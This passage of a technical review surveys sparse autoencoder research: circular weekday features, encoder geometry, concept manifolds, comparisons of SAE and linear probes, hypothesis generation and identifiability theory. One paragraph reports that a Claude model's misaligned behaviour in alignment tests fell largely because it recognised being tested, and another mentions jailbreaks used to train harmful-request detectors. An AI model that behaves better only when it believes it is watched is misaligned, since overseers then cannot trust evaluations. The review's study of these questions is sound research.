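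Engels and colleagues count a pattern that needs two numbers as a two-dimensional feature only if it doesn't split into simpler patterns after a rotation and a shift. A pattern splits when its two parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or when they never occur together, like two breeds of dog. A continuous ring doesn't split in either way. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so the researchers measured how closely each pattern fit them.

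Engels and colleagues searched for these patterns with SAEs trained on ordinary text. The sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect several latents on one circle. Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, could rebuild all seven days, but most days would need two of them at once, and their values would sum to 1.27 on average, compared with 1 if each day had its own latent. Neighbouring latents in the set of seven point in similar directions, so the team grouped latents by the angles between them. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and used PCA to look at the results.

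In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. The search used no labels for days or months, but the researchers spotted the circles by eye and recognised them from the words behind the points. Their statistical measures later ranked the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so an automatic search would have put all three near the top. The circles usually appeared in the second and third PCA directions, because the first tracked how strongly the group was active. The researchers found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

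### Testing whether the model uses the circle

Engels and colleagues tested the models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered only 8. GPT-2's activations also arrange the days of the week in a circle, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

For the two models that could do the task, the researchers used labelled examples to fit a circle to the activations at the word for the day. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. The position on the circle was therefore enough to set which day the model started from. Because the edit also removed everything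 else that varied, the result doesn't rule out that the unedited model also stores the day elsewhere.

They repeated the test in the plane that the SAE had found without labels, though they still used labels to fit the circle within it. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score, before the model converted scores into probabilities, averaged 2.01 above the original answer's. The lead was 2.58 with the plane fitted from labelled examples. But when they applied the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the labelled one gave none. The unsupervised search had found something the model uses, and its plane was more robust to the change of layer than the supervised one.

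### Seven groups or one continuous ring

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested a further test. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle of weekdays is more likely to be a single continuous representation than a set of separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test and found that "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

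Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with exact times. The days moved in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway to the next or previous one changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The model stores the time of day almost at right angles to the circle, along a direction that separates late from early times, and an equally large push along that direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

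Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 in equal steps. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Earlier work by Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues saw these only when they edited a late layer, where the activations feed almost directly into the output. When the text was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days instead of falling between them. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

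The weekdays therefore look like seven groups that happen to lie in a circle, and a curve drawn through a few group centres can pass through places the model never uses. This doesn't undermine the earlier interventions, which moved activations from one day's position to another's. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays take only seven values, and that colour, which varies continuously, might behave differently.

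### Shapes built into sparse autoencoders

An SAE's encoder partly determines whether the SAE can find a group or a curve. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the region of activation space in which a latent is active.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a latent has Wednesday's direction and an offset of −0.7. An ordinary Wednesday gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and an ordinary Tuesday gives 0 because its projection onto that direction, 0.62, is below the 0.7 threshold. But a Tuesday at twice the usual strength has a projection of 1.25 and gives 0.55, more than the ordinary Wednesday. Turning the latent's direction away from Tuesday brings it closer to Thursday, which causes the same problem. If strengths vary this much, no single latent of this type can pick out Wednesday.

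TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active, mostly those whose directions are closest in angle to the activation. This would separate Tuesday from Wednesday however strongly the day is represented, but it also gives a concept that varies in 100 dimensions only as many latents as one that varies in two.

| SAE type | Where a latent is active | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
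| TopK | Within a range of angles | Concepts that vary in more dimensions than the number of active latents |
| SpaDE | Near a point | Concepts that distance doesn't separate |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE. Its encoder computes the squared distance from the activation vector to each of a set of learned points. It turns these distances into latent activations that add up to 1, and sets the activations for distant points to zero. The number of active latents can therefore vary from one input to the next. For example, with squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 and a scaling factor of 1, the latent activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

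One test used artificial clusters in a plane and measured how well single latents matched each cluster. The measure was the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

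SpaDE also had the best-matching latents for ten classes of photographs in the vision model DINOv2. All these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, which suit a method based on distance, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as the best choice in general. But their results show that an SAE's encoder can cause it to miss a concept that is clearly present in the activations.

### Curves spread over many latents

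*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) examines how SAEs handle curves and curved surfaces, which it calls manifolds. It distinguishes three outcomes, which can be illustrated with the weekday circle. In *capture*, a small fixed set of latents rebuilds the whole shape, as four latents pointing right, left, up and down would for the circle. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the shape, such as a single day. *Dilution* lies in between, with many overlapping latents and no small set that can rebuild the whole shape.

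The first experiment used artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with each data point combining a few of them. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and many redundant latents covered the same shape when more were active.

To study a real model, the researchers wrote sentences in which only one thing varied, such as a temperature, a colour, an age or a year, and recorded the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of ordinary text and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. The improvement levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the curve had dimensions,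 which is an example of dilution. In the sentences about years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An automated description of one such latent could be accurate without revealing that the years form a curve.

A researcher who wants the whole curve therefore has to work out which latents belong together. The angles between latents, which Engels and colleagues relied on, can mislead. In the four-latent version of the weekday circle, "right" and "up" are perpendicular, so grouping by similar direction would separate them. Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which latents are active together, using a model from physics:

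p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active overall. The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. Jᵢⱼ is positive when latents i and j tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative when they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. A large Jᵢⱼ of either sign suggests that the two latents describe the same shape.

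This method correctly grouped nine latents from three known curves. Grouping them by similarity of direction failed, though a simpler measure of joint activity also worked. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracked measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still describe such grouping as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the pattern harder to see.

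### Whether every feature is a direction

Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs, questioned the assumptions behind them in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith sees strong evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that everything a network represents takes this form, or that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own.

In one of Smith's examples, a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary might learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "red circle", and miss the simpler set of six directions. In another example, a network counts how many times a calculation has repeated. It could represent this count as a direction, but no set of example inputs would reveal what that direction means, because it describes a step in the calculation rather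 than a property of the text.

Smith's most far-reaching objection is that a network's behaviour may reflect knowledge that isn't represented anywhere inside it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another as the result of a long search through possible continuations. Its choice shows that it rates the move more highly, but the reasons may not be represented anywhere in the program. If language models also work partly this way, a complete list of their directions would omit some of their abilities. That would be a serious problem for plans to make a model safe by checking every feature.

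The case for keeping directions is mainly practical. Olah had argued in Anthropic's update that the important part of the linear hypothesis is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Each point on it still defines a direction with a fixed meaning, so someone who cares only about Wednesday can use Wednesday's direction and accept a reading of 0.62 on Tuesdays. Olah wrote that "imperfect theories and frames can still be productive" and expected most existing methods to need little change.

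I think this answers the objection about curves better than the one about chess. A researcher can describe a circle with two directions, or with seven, and the weekday experiments show that edits based on such a description work. But a search through activations can't recover knowledge that never appears in them as a pattern. Smith's conclusion is compatible with both views, because finding one worrying representation requires only that some concepts are directions, while ruling out all worrying representations requires that every concept is.

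## Directions found without labels compared with directions found with labels

A search without labels may or may not return the concept a researcher needs. If the researcher knows the concept and can collect examples of it, they can train a probe to detect it directly. Three studies from 2025 tested whether SAEs are useful in that situation. In all three, simple methods that learn from labels usually did better, and Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its SAE research as a result. SAEs have done better when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

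### Probing with latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying tweets that express happiness or recognising basketball players from their names. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation vector at the last token. An ordinary probe is a classifier trained directly on these vectors. For an SAE probe, they passed the vectors through a published SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those.

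Both kinds of probe use labels, so the study tests whether an SAE's directions are a better starting point than the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the SAE's directions to help when labels were few or unreliable, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that can use every number in the activation vector.

The researchers compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then tested it on separate data. Choosing by test score would have made any extra method look useful, because each one adds another chance of a lucky result.

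| Setting | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly worse results on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
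| Changed inputs | Translated or altered texts, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest value in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to give weight to, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they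 found a strong enough baseline.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) came closer to directly comparing directions found with and without labels. They studied two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, and for each layer they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, most of them written by a language model. Some test examples used a word related to the concept, but in a different sense, to catch methods that respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

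The simplest labelled method takes the average activation vector of the examples with the concept and subtracts the average of those without it. The plain SAE method uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, so it needs no labelled examples. A third method ignores the descriptions and uses the training labels to pick the latent that best separates examples with the concept from those without it.

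To test steering, Wu and colleagues pushed the model's activations along each direction while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, one each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, or 0 if any mark is 0. For example, marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

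| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

On detection, using labels to choose the latent closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the plain SAE and the best method. So the SAE usually had a latent that tracked the examples, and the larger problem was that choosing by description picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions, which tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract themes. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the labelled examples were easy to separate, and a latent's score of 0.917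 doesn't show that it closely matches its concept.

Labels helped much less with steering. The difference between averages beat the plain SAE in 59% of comparisons, but the linear probe, which was excellent at detection, won only 43%. A probe only has to separate two sets of examples, and the direction that does this best may not change the output in the intended way. Using labels to choose the latent didn't improve steering. All of these methods did far worse than asking the model to include the concept, a kind of request its training had prepared it to follow.

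### Harmful intent and DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a practical task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. Their training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also turned some alarming text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The hardest test used datasets and jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

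An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of over 0.999 even on this test. No single SAE latent fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents did, and it performed well on new prompts of the same kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that a few meaningful latents would be less affected by accidental patterns in the training data. Further training of the SAEs on chat transcripts closed only about half of the gap.

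Part of the explanation is that the SAEs discarded relevant information. When the researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC barely fell on familiar prompts but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Another possibility is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not help. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that an ideal SAE would beat a linear probe on this task. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs as detectors than against the idea that latents correspond to real concepts.

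Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because of their own result and other negative ones, including poor results on removing knowledge from models. Their own result would not have been enough by itself. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. By late 2025 the team had also given up the broader aim of fully reverse-engineering networks, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why it now measures progress on concrete tasks.

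The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) involves awareness of being tested, a concept the researchers could name in advance. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The essay cites this as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

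### Finding concepts nobody asked for

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other differences before training any of the probes. The corrections probably improved the ordinary probe's results too, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful the SAE was.

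Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. The researchers could find the same mistakes with an ordinary probe, so SAEs aren't the only way to discover problems in a dataset, although the ready-made descriptions of their latents make it easier.

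Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are best at this kind of discovery. In detection and steering, someone specifies the concept before the work begins, whereas in discovery the concept is the output. The concept may be familiar, such as surprise, as long as the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the answer.

They offer two reasons why SAEs do worse on known concepts. A language model's training prepares it to follow a prompt, and an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. The second reason is not conclusive, because a classifier with little training data can benefit from having less information to sort through. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped SAEs would help in this way, and their experiments are better evidence against that hope than the argument about information.

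The main quantitative support for discovery comes from an earlier study by the same team. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, without using the outcome.
2. Use the outcome to select a small set of latents that predict it.
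3. Ask a language model to describe each selected latent from texts where it is strongly and weakly active.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks". To test it, another language model marks which texts in a separate set fit the description, and the researchers check whether those marks predict the outcome. The test doesn't use the SAE, so it can reveal that a latent's description is misleading.

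Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much a poor description can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts where a latent is active and texts where it isn't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. If S′ is the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description, then

|S′ − S| ≤ (1 − m) ÷ q

Here m is either the share of texts activating the latent that also fit the description or the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the latent, whichever is smaller. The denominator q is either the share of all texts that don't activate the latent or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is smaller. Suppose a latent is active on 5% of headlines and its description fits 5%, with 90% of each group also in the other, and the latent separates the outcomes by 0.30. Then m is 0.9 and q is 0.95, so the limit is 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11, and the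 description must separate the outcomes by at least 0.19.

The researchers tried this on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each. They compared it with a topic model that clusters embeddings (BERTopic), a network trained to predict the outcome through nameable units (NLParam), and a language model that proposes hypotheses from labelled examples (HypoGeniC). They counted a hypothesis as significant only if it still predicted the outcome on new texts when combined with the same method's other 19.

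| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC were trained on at most 20,000 texts to limit costs, which put them at a disadvantage on the reviews and speeches. On the headlines, every method had the full training set, and the SAE's lead was larger. On the speeches, the SAE method cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, compared with $70 and 15 hours for NLParam.

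The SAE's main advantage was that it produced more distinct findings. Its 20 hypotheses about headlines together predicted which of two headlines got more clicks with an AUROC of 0.69, only slightly better than NLParam's 0.66. On the reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings a little better than the SAE did, but partly by using hypotheses that restated the rating, such as disappointment with the meal. The SAE's hypotheses were more specific, and included food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

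Even here, the second step depended on the outcome. Clicks aren't labels for a concept, but they were used to select which latents to keep. The embeddings were also a text encoder's final outputs. The study was about headlines and speeches rather than the encoder, so a hypothesis could be true of headlines even if no network uses the corresponding direction.

Other researchers use the same approach to study language models through the models' outputs. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats the autoencoder's latents as tags and compares how often each applies to different models' answers. The comparison showed that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models.

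### Why both sets of results can hold

Unlike a method that uses labels to find a chosen concept, an unlabelled search returns directions that the researcher did not specify. Mistakes also matter less when the researcher is using those directions to generate hypotheses. If an SAE has no good latent for harmful intent, it fails as a detector of harmful intent. If it lacks a latent for one property of headlines, the researcher misses one hypothesis and can still test the others. The splitting and absorption described earlier are therefore a bigger problem for monitoring than for generating hypotheses.

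Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important. This is a serious objection for AI safety, since developers already know they want to detect deception and harmful requests. Discovery is more useful for failures developers haven't thought of, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting list of concepts is complete.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got better steering results from SAEs than earlier work did by using labels to choose the latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, they matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent matched a tag well if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. On several forums, steering with the best matches scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting.

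This result doesn't reverse the earlier comparison, because the two studies chose their concepts differently. Wu and colleagues sampled theirs from the published descriptions of latents, whether or not those descriptions were accurate. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches per forum, so they tested concepts that the SAE represented unusually well. They also tuned the steering strength more carefully for each latent. Their study shows that some latents steer well once they have accurate names, but it doesn't show how often an SAE contains the concept someone needs.

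In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data made from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. Researchers can still test each hypothesis from such an SAE on new texts, but its dictionary isn't a reliable inventory of what the network represents.

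## Whether the activations determine one set of concepts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and most of the SAEs missed more than 90% of those features. This may be because training failed to find the right dictionary, or because the activations fit many dictionaries equally well, in which case better training wouldn't help. The second possibility is called non-identifiability, and mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely when it occurs.

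Squires and Ravikumar define identifiability in terms of a distribution of concept strengths, c, and a mixing rule that turns these strengths into an activation vector, x. Concepts are identifiable under a set of assumptions about the distribution and the rule if all pairs that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of activations differ only in harmless ways, usually the order and scale of the concepts. The definition assumes that the complete distribution of activations is known, so collecting more data can't make unidentifiable concepts identifiable.

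### Why Gaussian concepts can rotate freely

The simplest failure takes a few lines to prove. Suppose the mixing is linear,

x = Gc

where each column of G is the direction of one concept. Suppose also that the concept strengths are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let R be any rotation, so that RRᵀ = I, and define new concepts c′ = Rᵀc. Then

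x = Gc = GRRᵀc = (GR)c′

The new strengths are also Gaussian with mean 0, and their covariance is RᵀIR = I, so they have the same distribution as the old ones. A Gaussian distribution with mean 0 depends only on its covariance, and the covariance of the activations is GGᵀ with the directions in G and GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ with those in GR. Both sets of directions therefore explain the activations exactly as well, and no measurement of the activations can distinguish them.

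The choice still matters to anyone who wants to edit the network. Suppose a layer has two units, and the first represents fur and the second grass. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which a person might call "fur and grass together" and "grass instead of fur". If an image has activations (2, 1), removing the first concept leaves (0, 1) under the original description and (0.5, −0.5) under the rotated one.

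Here the activations stay the same and only the description of them rotates, whereas Bau and colleagues' rotation test on image classifiers rotated the activations themselves. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call this ambiguity an old problem in statistics that affects any attempt to explain many measurements by a few hidden factors. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that two Gaussian concepts are enough to cause it, even if the others are not Gaussian, because that pair can rotate within its own plane.

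### What sparse concepts add

When concepts are sparse, their directions can be visible in the activations. For example, two concepts might each be absent 90% of the time and otherwise have a strength of about 3.2 or −3.2, equally often. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, as in the Gaussian case. If the two are independent, both are absent on 81% of inputs, exactly one is present on 18%, and both are present on 1%. So 95% of the inputs with at least one concept have activations exactly on one of two lines. On a graph, these activations form a cross whose arms point along the columns of G.

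PCA can't see the cross, because the variance is the same in every direction. The average fourth power of the projections does reveal it, since this measure gives much more weight to rare, large values:

| Distribution of each concept | Along a concept's direction | Halfway between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 |
| Sparse, as above | 10 | 6.5 |

A search for the directions with the highest value would find the arms in the sparse case, but no direction would stand out in the Gaussian case. Independent component analysis (ICA) works roughly this way, as does Varimax, a 1958 method that rotates the output of PCA. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes Varimax as rotating the factors towards non-Gaussian solutions.

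### What the assumptions leave undetermined

Squires and Ravikumar turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. Any rival explanation transforms the original concepts into new ones. The new concepts must still satisfy the assumptions about concepts, and some permitted mixing rule must produce the same activations from them. If only harmless transformations meet both requirements, the concepts are identifiable. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, including limits on how random the mixing can be.

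| Assumptions | Transformations that pass both tests |
|---|---|
| Independent concepts, any reversible mixing | Infinitely many, including some that scramble every concept |
| Independent Gaussian concepts of equal variance, linear mixing | All rotations and reflections |
| Independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian, linear mixing | Reordering, rescaling and changes of sign |
| At most s concepts active at once, linear mixing, any 2s directions linearly independent | Reordering, rescaling and changes of sign |

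The conditions on randomness matter because different concepts can explain the same activations. Suppose a unit is on for half of all inputs. It might detect, without error, a concept that is present in half of them. Or the concept might be present in three-quarters of inputs, with the unit turning on for only two-thirds of those. When the unit is off, the concept is certainly absent under the first explanation but has a 50% chance of being present under the second.

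The third row of the table is the classical result for linear ICA, which Comon proved in 1994. It requires at least as many units as concepts, so it doesn't cover superposition. It also requires the concepts to be statistically independent, but many concepts that people care about, such as dogs and fur, tend to occur together.

The fourth row covers dictionaries with more directions than units, and it requires every set of 2s directions to be linearly independent. Two different codes with at most s active entries each then can't produce the same activations. If they did, their difference would have at most 2s nonzero entries and G would map it to zero, so some set of 2s directions would be linearly dependent. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane meet the condition for s = 1, because any two of them are independent, but fail it for s = 2. With s = 2 and negative strengths allowed,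 the point (0.8, 0) can be either 0.8 of the first direction or −0.8 of each of the other two.

This argument shows that a known dictionary gives each activation vector only one code. Squires and Ravikumar's version of the theorem shows that the activations determine the dictionary too, but it assumes that every combination of s concepts can occur. A dictionary of 16,000 directions with 50 active at a time has about 10¹⁴⁵ combinations, and no real collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends identifiability to cases where the number of features is unknown, but it also needs a limit on how many are active at once.

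Even when the data determine the dictionary, an SAE's loss may be lower for a different one, as absorption shows. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are among the loss's best solutions when they are extremely sparse, meaning that an input almost never contains more than one. SAEs trained on GPT-4 or Claude typically use dozens or hundreds of latents per token, which is far from that limit.

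### Mixing that isn't linear

Whether the activations determine one set of concepts depends heavily on the assumption that mixing is linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing is unrestricted.

One way to build a solution works on any data, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* traces it to Darmois in 1952. Suppose the two measurements are people's heights and weights. The method replaces each height with its percentile in the population, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent, because the weight percentile is equally likely to be high or low whatever the person's height. Together they also determine the original height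 and weight. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair of independent "concepts", as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. If independence were the only requirement, a researcher could declare any measured variable to be one of the hidden concepts, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

Requiring concepts to be non-Gaussian doesn't help here. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains that a nonlinear function can give a concept any distribution, including a Gaussian one, so the concepts can again be rotated freely.

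*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that if two or more concepts are independent and have any smooth spread of values, infinitely many reversible functions can turn them into a different set of concepts with the same joint distribution. Each new concept depends on every old one. One such function converts each concept to a Gaussian, rotates them all together, and converts each one back.

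Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate factors such as shape and position. Random starting points and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They conclude that the task requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

SAEs assume the mixing is linear, so these results don't rule them out. But a researcher who drops that assumption loses the guarantee and needs either another kind of data or a different assumption. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* adds another observed variable, such as the time of each measurement, while *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* restricts which concepts can affect which measurements.

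### Conditions for an identifiable SAE

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a testable definition. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign.

The definition's two requirements, that the directions be the same and that the same concepts be active on each input, are separate. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Two runs could therefore learn identical directions but identify different concepts in the same sentence.

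Their main theorem gives conditions that prevent this. Reconstruction error must be low, and the strengths of active concepts must vary enough. Concepts must also occur in varied company, so that no two always appear together. Finally, concepts that occur in the data must have sufficiently distinct directions, in the sense that

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Gc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for some small δ. Consider two directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.9. Raising one strength by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is a change of squared length 2 in the code, but only 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 in the activations. A small reconstruction error could hide this large change in the code. With a dot product of 0.1, the activations would change by 1.8, which is much harder to miss. Classical theory applies this condition to every possible combination of concepts. Nelson and colleagues need it only for combinations formed from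 pairs of codes that actually occur.

A TopK SAE changed to fit the theory allows negative strengths and penalises overlapping directions. A further version computes the code in five steps instead of one. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the average similarity between matched directions from two runs, and the second is the overlap between the runs' sets of active latents. A perfect score is 1 for both.

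| Activations | Standard TopK | Negative strengths and penalty | The same with a five-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.93, 0.49 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.63, 0.15 | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.87 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.38 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.84, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.36 |

The five-step encoder nearly solved the artificial problems but lowered agreement on real activations, even though it reconstructed them most accurately. Nelson and colleagues think training fails to find the best solution on real activations. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths without the penalty gave the best agreement, at 0.87 and 0.63, so the penalty didn't help the way the theory would suggest.

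### Artificial data with known directions

Artificial data let researchers distinguish a failure of identifiability from a failure of training. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, a ratio similar to that of many real SAEs. They made each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of these directions with varying positive strengths. They then set the SAEs to have 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real model.

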